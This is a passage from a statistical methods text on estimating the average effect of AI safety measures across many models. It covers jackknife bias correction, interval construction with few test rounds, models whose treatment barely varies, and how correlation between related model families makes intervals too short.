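This bias can arise when a regression estimates a separate baseline for each unit and the outcome isn't a linear function of the baseline. Suppose an evaluator attacks each model once without a filter and once with one, records only success or failure, and fits a logistic regression with a separate baseline for each model. Errors in the baselines distort the estimated effect of the filter. As the number of models grows, the estimated log odds ratio approaches twice its true value, so a true odds ratio of 3 would appear as 9.

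Let b be the estimate from all T rounds and b̄ the average of the T estimates that each leave out one round. The corrected estimate is

Tb − (T − 1)b̄

If the bias is B/T with all T rounds, it is B/(T − 1) with one round left out. Multiplying the first estimate by T and the second by T − 1 makes the bias B in both, so subtracting the second product from the first removes it.

A plain average of gains doesn't need this correction, because its leave-one-round-out values average to b and the formula returns b unchanged. Fernández-Val and Weidner show that linear regressions with strictly exogenous treatments don't have this bias either.

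The correction works well when there are enough periods. Fernández-Val and Weidner simulated a nonlinear regression for 664 women over nine years. The uncorrected estimates were about 15% too large, and the 95% interval for the effect of having very young children contained the true value in only 58% of data sets. A jackknife that left out both women and years in turn reduced the bias to between −4% and −6% and raised coverage to between 93% and 97%.

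The bias usually has a smaller second part, C/T², which the correction turns into −C/(T(T − 1)). With only three rounds, this part changes from C/9 to −C/6, which is larger in magnitude. Leaving out single rounds also requires the rounds to be independent of one another, which Fernández-Val and Weidner call a very restrictive condition for data collected over time. An evaluator who refines the attacks from one round to the next would violate it.

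### Comparing halves of the rounds

Correcting the bias still leaves the evaluator without an interval. Higgins (2026), in *Jackknife Inference for Fixed Effects Models*, obtains both from a few large parts of the data. The simplest version computes the estimate b from all the rounds, b₁ from the first half and b₂ from the second half. The interval is

2b − (b₁ + b₂)/2 ± 12.7 × |b₁ − b₂|/2

The estimate from each half has about twice the bias of the estimate from the whole, so the bias cancels in the centre of the interval. The difference between the two halves measures how noisy the estimate is. There is only one such difference, so the multiplier comes from the t distribution with one degree of freedom.

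For a plain average, the centre is b. Suppose a fourth round had an average gain of 6 points, so that the four averages are 9, 6, 3 and 6. The first two rounds average 7.5 and the last two average 4.5, and leaving out each half in turn gives an interval from −13.1 to 25.1. Leaving out one round at a time would give a narrower interval, from 2.1 to 9.9, because it has three degrees of freedom instead of one.

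Three rounds can't be divided into equal halves, but Higgins also describes a version with thirds and two degrees of freedom. In a three-round study, each third is a single round, so for a plain average this version gives the same interval as leaving out one round at a time, from −1.5 to 13.5.

The theory behind the method doesn't cover tests with few rounds either, because it assumes that the numbers of units and periods both grow without limit. Estimates from long blocks are close to normally distributed, and they are nearly independent even if neighbouring periods depend on each other, because most of this dependence stays inside a block. Single rounds don't guarantee either property, so with three rounds the interval is reliable only if the round averages are themselves independent and roughly normal.

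The smallest simulation in the paper has 100 units and ten periods, with a true effect of 0.5 and a treatment that depends on the previous outcome. The ordinary interval contained the true effect in 41% of data sets. The interval from two halves contained it in 95%, but its average width was 2.12, more than four times the effect. When Higgins added comparisons between fifths of the units, the average width fell to 0.42, and the interval contained the true effect in 93% of data sets.

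Those extra comparisons are less suitable when gains vary between models. The simulated effect was the same for every unit, so differences between groups of units and differences between halves of the periods measured the same kind of noise. When gains vary, differences between groups of models also include that variation, while differences between rounds don't. Averaging the two would give a standard error that fits neither claim.

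### Measuring how much gains vary between models

An evaluator may want to know how much gains vary between models as well as their average. Measures of spread depend on squared gains, so the earlier example from *Leave-out estimation of variance components*, in which the jackknife fails, is relevant. Its target is the average of the squared true effects, and each unit has T independent observations with noise variance σ².

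The simple estimate squares each unit's average and then averages the squares. It is too high by σ²/T. Leaving out a single observation raises the noise variance of one unit from σ²/T to σ²/(T − 1), and leaves all the other units unchanged. The jackknife scales this small change up by the total number of observations and, when there are many units, subtracts σ²/(T − 1) instead of σ²/T. The remaining bias is

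σ²/T − σ²/(T − 1) = −σ²/(T(T − 1))

With T = 2, the correction therefore reverses the sign of the bias but leaves its size unchanged. The table shows the bias, in squared points, when there are many models and the noise variance is 36 per round.

| Rounds | No correction | Leaving out single results | Leaving out whole rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +18 | −18 | 0 |
| 3 | +12 | −6 | 0 |
| 4 | +9 | −3 | 0 |
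| 12 | +3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Leaving out whole models wouldn't change the bias, because the estimate is a plain average of one squared gain per model, and the leave-one-model-out averages have the same mean.

Leaving out whole rounds is exactly right here because each round gives the same amount of information about every unit. This is no longer true in the paper's next example, where each unit has its own response to a treatment of varying strength. The treatment is far from its average in only three periods, so leaving out one of them makes the estimates much noisier. With many periods, the estimated average squared response is too high by 0.17σ² before the correction and too low by 0.23σ² after it.

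In the with-and-without design, an evaluator can avoid the problem by estimating the noise variance directly from the variation across rounds and subtracting it. In the eight-model example, this leaves the variance of about 20.6 used earlier, or a standard deviation of 4.5 points. A jackknife that left out single results would subtract about 17 on average instead of 12, which would give a standard deviation of 3.9. If the evaluator didn't subtract the noise at all, the standard deviation would be 5.7.

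### Median gains

A few vulnerable models can dominate the average gain, so an evaluator might prefer to report the median. But the leave-one-out standard error is unreliable for a median, even with many independent models.

The eight estimated gains, in order, are −2, 1, 3, 4, 6, 9, 12 and 15, and their median is 5. Leaving out any of the four lowest gives a median of 6, and leaving out any of the four highest gives 4. The jackknife variance is therefore (7/8) × 8 × 1² = 7, and the standard error is 2.65.

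This result depends entirely on the gap between the two middle gains, 4 and 6. If model E had gained 8 points instead of 6, the median would have risen by only one point, but the standard error would have doubled to 5.29. If model E had gained 4 points, the standard error would have been zero.

Testing more models doesn't solve the problem, because the gap between the two middle gains shrinks as N grows but stays just as variable relative to its average size. For a large, even number of models with a smooth distribution of gains, the jackknife variance is on average twice the true variance of the median. But in 39% of studies it is less than a quarter of the true variance, and the normal 95% interval contains the true median only about 69% of the time.

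A simple alternative is to sort the eight estimated gains and use two of them as the ends of the interval. Each estimate is equally likely to fall above or below the population median of such estimates. If the models are independent, the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest gain, here 1 to 12 points, has a 93% chance of containing that median. The range from the lowest to the highest has a 99.2% chance.

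Arellano, Higgins and Weidner (2026), in *Quantile Methods in Large Panels with Fixed Effects*, study a separate problem with medians, which concerns bias correction rather than standard errors. They use quantile regression, which estimates how a treatment changes the median or another percentile of an outcome, and they give each unit its own baseline. Their estimate generally has a bias proportional to 1/T, unless the treatment has the same effect at every percentile.

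Leaving out one period at a time, as Hahn and Newey do, does not remove this bias. A percentile of a few observations depends on rounding. For example, the median of an odd number of observations is one of them, while the median of an even number lies between two. The jackknife multiplies the estimates based on T and T − 1 periods each by a large number before subtracting, which magnifies these small differences.

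The correction can also make the estimate much noisier. Its variance may shrink in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/(NT), in which case adding periods no longer makes the estimate more precise. Arellano and colleagues show that averaging over subsamples with half the periods removes the main bias without this loss of precision, but their proof again requires many periods.

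## How many rounds each model needs

The argument for few rounds allows each model's estimate to be imprecise, but it requires the noise in each estimate to have a finite variance. Otherwise, averaging over more models may not reduce the noise. With few rounds, this condition can fail when a measure is applied at different strengths. If the strength hardly changes from round to round for one model, its estimated gain can be off by a huge amount, and that model can outweigh all the others in the average.

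### Counting rounds and coefficients

Lu and Su require more than K + 1 rounds per model, where K is the number of treatments (here, safety measures) and the 1 accounts for the model's baseline. Testing one safety measure therefore takes at least three rounds, and testing two takes at least four. The econometrician Gary Chamberlain established the same condition in 1992 for panels in which every unit has its own coefficients.

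A model's baseline and gain are two unknowns, so fitting them to scores from three rounds leaves a remainder that depends only on the round effects and the noise. Averaging these remainders over many models reveals the round effects. With only two rounds, the baseline and gain fit both scores exactly and leave no remainder.

Suppose 75 of 100 models have a filter only in round 2, and their scores rise by 9 points on average. The other 25 have it only in round 1, and their scores fall by 3. Every model may gain 6 points from the filter, with round 2 being 3 points easier. Or the rounds may be equally hard, with the first group gaining 9 points and the second gaining 3, which makes the average gain 7.5. Testing more models of both kinds would not show which explanation is right. Pesaran and Yang can handle two periods only by assuming that the relation between gains and treatments stays the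 same over time. This assumption rules out the second explanation, in which the filter moves from models with small gains to models with large ones.

In general, when the number of periods equals the number of coefficients, Chamberlain's measure of the information in the data is zero, and no well-behaved estimator has an error that shrinks like 1/√N (Chen, Jin and Ren, 2026, *Local Polynomial Estimation in Irregular Correlated Random Coefficient Panel Data Models*).

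The count does not apply to the with-and-without design, where even one round gives an estimate.

### Dividing by almost nothing

Three rounds are enough to compute an estimate, but it may still be a very bad one. Leaving round effects aside, a model's estimated gain is

ĝᵢ = Σₜ (xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ)(yᵢₜ − ȳᵢ) / Sᵢ

where Sᵢ is the sum of squared deviations of the treatment from its average, as before. If each score has noise variance σ², the estimated gain has noise variance σ²/Sᵢ.

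Suppose a filter's strength can be set between 0 and 10, and the gain is the rise in the safety score per unit of strength. Model A is tested at strengths 2, 5 and 8, so S, the sum of squared deviations from the mean strength, is 18. Model B is tested at 4.9, 5 and 5.1, so its S is 0.02. If both models score 3 points too high in the last round by chance, the error in the estimated gain is 3 × 3/18 = 0.5 points per unit for model A and 0.1 × 3/0.02 = 15 points per unit for model B. Model B's error alone would move an average over 100 models by 0.15 points per unit.

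With a noise variance of 18 per score, as in the staged example, the estimated gain has a noise variance of 1 for model A and 900 for model B. If the other 99 models resemble A, model B accounts for 90% of the noise variance in the average.

How often this happens depends on how the strengths, or doses, are generated. Suppose they are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1. Then Sᵢ has a chi-squared distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. If the scores have normal noise, the noise in ĝᵢ follows a t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom, apart from a scale factor. With two rounds this is the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The average of 100 independent errors from the same Cauchy distribution has the same distribution as a single error.

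With three rounds, the errors have a mean but an infinite variance. With four or more rounds, the variance is finite, and the expected value of 1/Sᵢ is 1/(T − 3).

| Rounds | Expected value of 1/S | Expected value of 1/S² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 4 | 1.00 | Infinite |
| 5 | 0.50 | Infinite |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

With three rounds, S is less than a hundredth of its average value for about 1% of models. With six rounds, this happens for about three models in 100,000.

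The last column matters for Lu and Su's theorem, whose proof requires the average of 1/Sᵢ² over the models to stay bounded as N grows. They note that a finite expected value is sufficient. For a normal dose, that expected value is finite only with six or more rounds, when it equals 1/((T − 3)(T − 5)).

This number follows from applying Lu and Su's condition to a normal dose, though they do not state it. It agrees with an example in Pesaran and Yang, whose result on the mean group estimator requires the same expected value to be finite. They find that it is finite if T is greater than 5. The requirement is hard to avoid when the doses of different models are independent draws from one distribution, because an average of positive numbers with an infinite expected value grows without limit as more are averaged.

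Three rounds per model meet the count requirement. Four make the variance finite if the noise is equally large at every dose, and with six the theorem covers a normally distributed dose. The theorem's condition may be stricter than the interval needs, because the theorem also covers noise whose variance depends on the dose.

Pesaran and Yang use a tail index to measure how quickly very large values of 1/S become rare. A higher index means fewer extreme values. With one normally distributed dose, the index equals (T − 1)/2. Their condition holds only if the index exceeds 2. In their simulations, estimates of the index were clearly above 2 with at least six periods for one treatment, eight for two and ten for three.

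### On/off measures and planned doses

An on/off measure avoids the problem as long as every model is observed in both states. S is smallest when the measure is on, or off, in only one round. It then equals (T − 1)/T, which is two thirds with three rounds, so the noise variance of an estimated gain is at most 1.5 times that of a single score, before allowing for round effects. Both groups in the staged example are at this limit.

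An evaluator who sets the doses can protect a graded measure in the same way. Running every model at strengths 0, 5 and 10, in any order, always gives S = 50, so three rounds are enough.

The danger arises when the evaluator observes the doses instead of setting them. Providers may choose their own filter strengths, for instance, or screen a share of traffic that drifts slightly from month to month. If a provider never changes its setting, S = 0 and its model's gain can't be estimated, so a plain average can only describe the remaining models.

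### The errors in Lu and Su's simulations

Lu and Su drew their doses from normal distributions and added common shocks, so infinite variance should show up in their results for three rounds. In their first design, where all gains are equal, the error comes entirely from noise. The table shows the mean squared error, multiplied by 100, of the two-way mean group estimator and its ridge version.

| N | Main, T = 3 | Main, T = 5 | Main, T = 10 | Ridge, T = 3 | Ridge, T = 5 |
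|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.35 | 1.20 | 0.62 | 3.02 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 6.42 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 1.74 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 2.08 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.29 |

When the variance is finite, doubling the number of units should roughly halve the mean squared error. It does with five rounds. With three rounds, the error falls by only 13% from 50 to 100 units and then by two thirds from 100 to 200. The three-round error is also six to twelve times as large as the five-round error.

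Such jumps are typical when the variance is infinite, because a few extreme data sets dominate the result. In a simulation with 250 data sets, one data set whose estimate is off by 3 adds 3.6 to a number in this table.

Results in the other designs are less uniform. In the design with two treatments and four rounds, which is just as close to the minimum count, the main estimator's error was 16.43, 7.86 and 7.78 for the three sample sizes, so the last doubling of the sample size barely reduced the error. In the third design, however, the error with three rounds roughly halved each time, from 5.43 to 2.70 to 1.36. Extreme data sets are rare enough that 250 repetitions can miss them.

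### Why coverage held

Despite these errors, coverage with the fewest rounds was as good as with ten. These designs meet Lu and Su's independence assumptions, but with fewer than six rounds they violate the condition on 1/S², so the theorem cannot explain the result.

This is partly because the error that moves the average also widens the interval, as in the earlier example of a single noisy model. Bakirov and Székely's guarantee for the t interval applies however small some of the Sᵢ are, provided that the true gains are equal, the noise is normal and there are no round effects.

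Three rounds are also a borderline case, because the variance is infinite but the typical error of the average still shrinks about as fast as √(ln N/N), only slightly slower than 1/√N. With such tails, the average divided by its estimated standard error still approaches a normal distribution.

Pesaran and Yang's simulations with two periods and no period effects are a more extreme test, because the errors don't have a mean. With a true average of 1 and gains unrelated to the treatment, the plain mean group estimator had a root mean squared error between 73 and 114, and adding units did not reduce it. But tests rejected the true value in only 1.5% to 2.4% of data sets, so the intervals covered it about 98% of the time.

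On this evidence, infinite variance mainly makes the interval erratic and sometimes too wide to be useful. The interval still contains the true average about as often as it should, but an evaluator with three rounds of uncontrolled doses may learn very little from it.

### Dropping models whose treatment hardly varies

The obvious remedy is to leave out models like B. Bryan Graham and James Powell developed this approach in 2012 for panels with as many periods as coefficients. They divide the units into stayers, whose treatment changes little or not at all, and movers. They estimate the period effects from the stayers' scores, because when a unit's treatment stays the same, its score can change only because of the period or noise. They then estimate the average gain from the movers alone.

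The drawback is a bias whenever movers and stayers have different average gains. Suppose 10% of models are stayers, which hardly change their filter strength because they already resist most attacks. If stayers gain 4 points per unit of filter strength and movers gain 8, the true average is 7.6, but the estimate approaches 8.

Graham and Powell remove this bias in large samples by lowering the threshold for dropping a unit as N grows, but this keeps noisier estimates in the average. As Chen and colleagues explain, the threshold has to fall so quickly that the error of the average shrinks more slowly than N^(−1/3). Halving the error then takes more than eight times as many units, instead of the usual four.

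The bias can also make coverage much too low, which did not happen with the plain average. Sasaki and Ura (2021), in *Slow Movers in Panel Data*, simulated panels with many units whose treatment barely varies. Conventional 95% intervals covered the true average in 37% to 93% of data sets, depending on the design. Their method estimates a correction for the units below the threshold by fitting one curve to all of them together, which avoids dividing by any single unit's tiny variation. Its coverage was 93% to 96%.

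Chen and colleagues estimate how the average gain depends on the amount of variation among movers just above the threshold, then extend that curve to the units below it. The error can shrink at a rate of almost N^(−2/5) with a straight line and almost N^(−3/7) with a quadratic curve.

Both corrections assume that gains change smoothly as the variation in treatment approaches zero. This assumption would be doubtful if, for example, the providers that never adjust their filters were a distinct group with unusually robust models. Chen and colleagues also rule out a sizeable share of units having no variation, whereas Sasaki and Ura allow it.

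### Shrinking instead of dropping

Pesaran and Yang keep every unit with any variation but limit the damage it can do. For one treatment, their threshold is

a = S̄ × N^(−1/3)

where S̄ is the average of the Sᵢ. If Sᵢ is below a, they divide by a instead of Sᵢ, which multiplies the estimated gain by Sᵢ/a. They then average the results and divide by the average multiplier, so that the shrinkage does not pull the overall estimate towards zero.

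With 100 models and S̄ = 18, the threshold is 3.9. The lucky 3 points that raised model B's estimated gain by 15 now raise it by only 0.08, before the final division. With three rounds and normal doses of equal variance, the rule would shrink about 19% of the 100 models.

The table compares the methods in simulations with 1,000 units, a true average of 1 and gains related to the treatment. The first three result columns show root mean squared errors.

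| Periods | Plain average | Dropping | Shrinking | Units dropped | Units shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.5 | 0.653 | 0.299 | 4.1% | 27.5% |
| 3 | 0.425 | 0.234 | 0.183 | 1.3% | 12.2% |
| 4 | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.138 | 0.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 0.123 | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| 6 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.0% | 1.8% |

By six periods, the choice hardly matters. With three periods, the plain average is still erratic, with an error of 0.425 for 1,000 units, 1.055 for 2,000 and 0.436 for 5,000.

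Some of the advantage of shrinking over dropping comes from the higher threshold. When Pesaran and Yang let both thresholds fall at similar rates as N grew, the gap with two periods and 1,000 units was much smaller, with errors of 0.307 for shrinking and 0.392 for dropping.

Shrinking also introduces bias, because units with little variation get less weight. With two periods, the bias was 0.026 for 1,000 units and 0.016 for 10,000, where coverage had fallen to 93.8%. With three periods, it was at most 0.007. This difference fits Pesaran and Yang's theorem, which requires the threshold to fall faster than N^(−1/T) for a normal dose. The recommended N^(−1/3) is therefore too slow for two periods and exactly on the border for three. They still prefer it for two periods because it gave better results in simulations.

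The theorem also implies slower convergence. With the recommended threshold, the error should fall at the rate N^(−1/3), and with two periods, no permitted threshold gives a faster rate than N^(−1/4). The simulated error fell somewhat faster. With two periods, ten times as many units reduced it by a factor of 2.6, whereas N^(−1/3) would imply a factor of 2.2. But all of these simulations had at least 1,000 units.

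The only direct evidence on a remedy for studies of 50 to 200 models comes from Lu and Su's ridge version, which adds a small constant to every model's average squared variation, Sᵢ/T. The constant is the median of these values divided by N. With 100 models, this shrinks the estimated gain by about 1% for a model with median variation and by half for a model with a hundredth of that variation.

In the first design with three rounds, the ridge version reduced the mean squared error by 52% to 73%. With five rounds it made no difference, and with ten rounds and 50 units it was slightly worse than the main estimator, at 0.69 compared with 0.62.

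Lu and Su do not rescale the result, so the ridge estimate is too low even if all models have the same gain. In simulations with three rounds, the ridge estimate was on average 3% to 4% below the true value, and the main estimator was 0.4% to 2.5% below. For a safety measure that works, this error is cautious because it understates the gain, and it is small compared with the noise that the ridge estimate removes.

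### What a third round adds in real data

Pesaran and Yang applied the estimators to 1,358 households in poor rural communities in Nicaragua to estimate the percentage by which the calories available to a household rise when its spending rises by 1%. Spending is a graded treatment that no researcher controls, and in many households it hardly changed from year to year. The table shows estimates without year effects, with standard errors in brackets.

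| Method | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled estimator | 0.657 (0.029) | 0.659 (0.023) |
| Dropping | 0.455 (0.100) | 0.603 (0.035) |
| Shrinking | 0.562 (0.043) | 0.590 (0.028) |

With two years of data, the estimate depended heavily on whether the remedy was dropping or shrinking. Dropping removed 3.8% of the households, shrinking affected 27.1%, and the two estimates differed by 0.11. A third year of data reduced these shares to 1.2% and 10.9% and the difference to 0.01. It also cut the standard error by almost two thirds for dropping and by a third for shrinking.

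Three years were still too few, since the estimated tail index was about 0.95, far below the required 2 and close to the 1 that a normal dose would give. Tests also rejected the pooled estimator's assumption that responses are unrelated to spending patterns, with p-values of 0.015 for two years and 0.006 for three.

Even in these data, it is uncertain whether dropping or shrinking biases the average up or down. In simulations calibrated to the same application, Chen and colleagues found that households with more variable incomes tended to respond less, so giving less weight to stable households would make the average too low. Pesaran and Yang's results suggest the opposite, because the pooled estimator gives the most weight to households with variable spending and produced the highest estimates.

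## Whether the models are independent of one another

For noise to cancel in an average over models, the errors must have finite variance and be unrelated across models. Correlated errors matter less when there are many rounds, because most of a model's noise then cancels over its own rounds. With three rounds, the cancelling has to come from averaging over models. In the eight-model example, each estimated gain has a noise variance of about 12 after three rounds, which adds 12/8 = 1.5 to the variance of the average if the errors are unrelated. If the noise had a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of models, it would add 4.65. After twelve rounds, the two figures would be 0.38 and 1.16.

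For claims about a wider population, the true gains must be independent too, and extra rounds don't help with that.

AI models are often related. Developers release several sizes of a model trained on similar data, and other developers fine-tune published models or train new ones on their answers (distillation). *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models, including Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on answers from its R1 model. Developers train even models without a common ancestor on much of the same web text, and may train them to refuse harmful requests in similar ways.

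Common statistical methods ignore relationships between models. For example, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) combines the effects of alignment training on different models using a standard random-effects formula, which treats the models' effects as independent of one another.

### How correlation shortens the interval

Suppose that all the estimated gains have variance ω² and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

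Var(m) = (ω²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

The jackknife uses only the spread of the gains around their average. Positively correlated gains lie closer together, so the expected value of s² is ω²(1 − r) and

E[V] = (ω²/N) × (1 − r)

The true variance is therefore larger than the expected jackknife variance by the factor

(1 + (N − 1)r)/(1 − r)

Correlation between the models makes the interval too short because it makes the average less certain while making the gains look more consistent. With eight models and r = 0.3, the estimated variance of the average is too small by a factor of 3.1/0.7 = 4.4, so the interval is too short by a factor of √4.4, or about 2.1. The standard error in the example should then be 4.25 instead of 2.02, and the t interval should run from −4.0 to 16.0 instead of from 1.2 to 10.8.

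The table shows the factor by which the interval is too short and, in brackets, the coverage of a nominal 95% t interval if the gains are normally distributed.

| Models (N) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.4 (87%) | 2.1 (70%) | 3.0 (54%) |
| 30 | 2.1 (67%) | 3.7 (41%) | 5.6 (28%) |
| 100 | 3.5 (43%) | 6.6 (23%) | 10.0 (16%) |

Adding equally correlated models makes coverage worse, because the jackknife interval keeps shrinking while the true standard error never falls below ω√r. The effective number of independent models, a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, expresses the same limit:

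N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

Eight models with r = 0.3 give as much information about the average as 2.6 independent models. However many models are tested, this equivalent number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 here. It differs from the effective number of clusters described earlier, which measures how unequal the clusters are.

If the correlations differ between pairs, both formulas still hold with r as the average over all pairs. A few related models in an otherwise diverse group therefore have a limited effect. If eight models form four families of two, with a correlation of 0.6 within families and zero between them, the average is 0.6/7, or about 0.09. The interval is then too short by a factor of 1.3, and its coverage is 87%.

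An evaluator can't use the table of results to estimate a correlation that all the models share. Whatever causes the correlation would raise or lower every gain together, and the jackknife can't detect such a shift, just as it can't detect the effect of shared prompts. If all current models respond well to a filter because they learned from similar web text, the shift is part of the true average for current models. It becomes an error when the evaluator extends the claim to models trained in other ways. For a claim about current models, the main danger is that some of the tested models are more closely related than others.

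### Correlated errors on test questions

Most of the evidence on how similar models are comes from their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and how 71 models answered 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 13% and 33%. Some of this agreement may only mean that certain wrong answers are tempting.

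On the first leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company, and a shared base architecture added about 8 more. On the second, a shared company added only 2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5. The strongest models may therefore be the least independent, even when they come from different companies.

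Public information about a model's origins can be incomplete. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 vision-language models from eight families on questions about images. On the main benchmark of about 20,000 questions, the models carried as much information as 2.86 independent ones, by a measure based on the full correlation matrix. Kish's formula gives 1.75. Shared family explains little of this dependence. If every pair had only the average correlation between models from different families, Kish's formula would still give just 1.79.

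Three other studies compare correlations within and between families. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to judge labels for online shopping. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of 15 models to recognise false claims. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, and averaged about 350 answers per model and question.

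| Study | Correlation of errors within families | Correlation of errors between families |
|---|---|---|
| Bugaud | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.833 | 0.825 |

Fortuna and Bertalanič found no significant difference between the two correlations in their study (p = 0.36). But a few questions with extremely large or small answers inflate both correlations, and more robust measures give an average of 0.64 to 0.67 over all pairs. Models of the same generation were slightly more alike than others (0.871 compared with 0.824, p = 0.02). These tests compare pairs of models, and the pairs are not independent because each model appears in 14 of them.

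Gorbett and colleagues handled this problem by shuffling the family labels of whole models. The difference between families remained when they excluded families with only one model, but was no longer significant when they compared only models of similar size. That comparison used just 72 combinations of model pair and data set, so it may have been too small to detect a real difference.

In all four studies, models from different families also make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models from seven families, used as judges, were equivalent to about two independent votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models were still equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.2. By Kish's formula, both results correspond to an average correlation between 0.4 and 0.5.

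### Whether gains are correlated too

None of these figures can directly replace r in the variance factor, because they describe errors on questions rather than gains from a safety measure. Much of the correlation in errors arises because some questions are hard for every model, and that shared difficulty largely cancels out of the gain. Gains could therefore be much less correlated than errors, though they could also be more correlated if, for example, a filter fixes a weakness that models in one family share.

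No published study appears to have measured how strongly gains from a safety measure are correlated between related models, so the value of 0.3 used above is an assumption.

The nearest evidence comes from medicine. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 models from seven families 200 radiology questions under six conditions, such as with or without retrieved documents. Differences in how families responded to the conditions explained 4% of the variance in high-risk errors and 8% of the variance in dangerous overconfidence, meaning risky wrong answers that a model gives consistently. These figures don't show whether models from the same family respond alike, because seven randomly chosen groups would be expected to explain 6/33 of the variation in how models respond, which could be as much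 as 8% or 9% of the total variance for both measures.

The study suggests how gains might become correlated. When the models received an explanation written by a clinician who knew the correct answer, high-risk errors fell for all 34 models, from an average of 12.0% to 2.6%. The typical spread within a family shrank from 3.8 to 1.0 points, and the families with the lowest initial accuracy gained the most accuracy. If a safety measure brings nearly every model to the same level, each model's gain depends mainly on where it started, so models in the same family with similar starting scores have similar gains.

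Gupta and Tanwisuth found that all 13 models were more willing to refuse when the system prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering. This shared direction describes the average effect, which the evaluator wants to estimate, and is not evidence of correlation. Gains are correlated if related models depart from that average together. The experiment is suited to measuring this because it used 72 different system prompts per model. For each pair of models, an analyst could check whether the same prompts have unusually large or small effects on both.

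Two studies of other kinds of gains suggest different answers. *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (2026) examined how models from five families respond to training in mathematics, code, science and reading. Letting the predicted response differ by family reduced the squared prediction error by 17.3% overall, by 48.0% in science and by almost nothing in mathematics. This suggests that models from the same family can respond alike, depending on the type of training.

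*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), on the other hand, found that the effects of 25 optimised prompts on one measure of accuracy in a toxicity test had a correlation of only 0.28 between two models. Noise can't explain the low correlation, because the effects were almost identical in two halves of the test. Even this 0.28 isn't an estimate of r, because some prompts may work better than others on every model, and data from only two models can't separate those average effects from shared departures.

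### Leaving out a whole family

If models are related within families but not between them, the evaluator can treat each family as a cluster and leave out one whole family at a time. Suppose the eight models in the example form four families of two, in the order listed.

| Family | Estimated gains | Family average | Average of the other six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4, 9 | 6.5 | 5.83 |
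| C and D | −2, 12 | 5.0 | 6.33 |
| E and F | 6, 1 | 3.5 | 6.83 |
| G and H | 15, 3 | 9.0 | 5.00 |

The squared differences between the values in the last column and 6 add up to 1.83. With four families instead of eight models, the jackknife multiplies this sum by 3/4, which gives a variance of 1.375 and a standard error of 1.17. The degrees of freedom fall from seven to three, so the t multiplier rises from 2.36 to 3.18. The interval runs from 2.3 to 9.7 points.

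This interval is narrower than the one from leaving out single models, 1.2 to 10.8, even though its multiplier is larger. It is narrower because the two models in a family happen to differ a lot, especially C and D, so their deviations partly cancel within the family. The cancellation doesn't show that related models respond in opposite ways, because family averages this close together would occur in about 13% of studies even if all eight models were independent and normally distributed. The standard error is also very imprecise with only four families, and the 95% interval for its true value is 0.7 to 4.4 points.

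Grouping the same eight gains differently gives a very different result. If the families were C and F, H and A, E and B, and D and G, models in the same family would have similar gains, the standard error would be 2.99, and the interval would be −3.5 to 15.5. The evaluator should therefore decide on the families before seeing the gains, rather than choose whichever grouping gives the narrower interval.

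Leaving out families of two makes the interval about 28% wider on average when all the models are independent, without improving coverage. When models in the same family have a correlation of 0.6, it raises coverage from 87% to 95%. The interval widens less in larger studies. With the 34 models and seven families of Wind and colleagues, the multiplier would rise only from 2.03 to 2.45, although unequal family sizes could cause further problems. In *SafeRI*, where three of the four models are from the Qwen family, there would be only two families, and the multiplier would be 12.7.

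Leaving out one family at a time doesn't correct for correlation that extends across all the families. If any two of the eight models have a correlation of 0.3, leaving out models in pairs gives the same expected variance estimate as leaving them out singly, so the standard error is still too small by a factor of 2.1. Coverage rises from 70% to 77%, but only because the multiplier is larger.

It can also be difficult to decide which models belong in the same cluster. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is related to models from two companies, so a cautious evaluator would put it in one cluster with both the Llama models and any other DeepSeek models in the study. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue that counting providers or families is a poor way to judge whether models fail independently. They measured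 how similarly 38 models write by testing how well their answers to open-ended prompts compress together. Pairs that were less similar by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten other benchmarks, but the relationship was modest (average partial correlation −0.22). A measure like this could help identify pairs that may not be independent, but it is too weak to define the clusters on its own.

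### Which dependence Lu and Su allow

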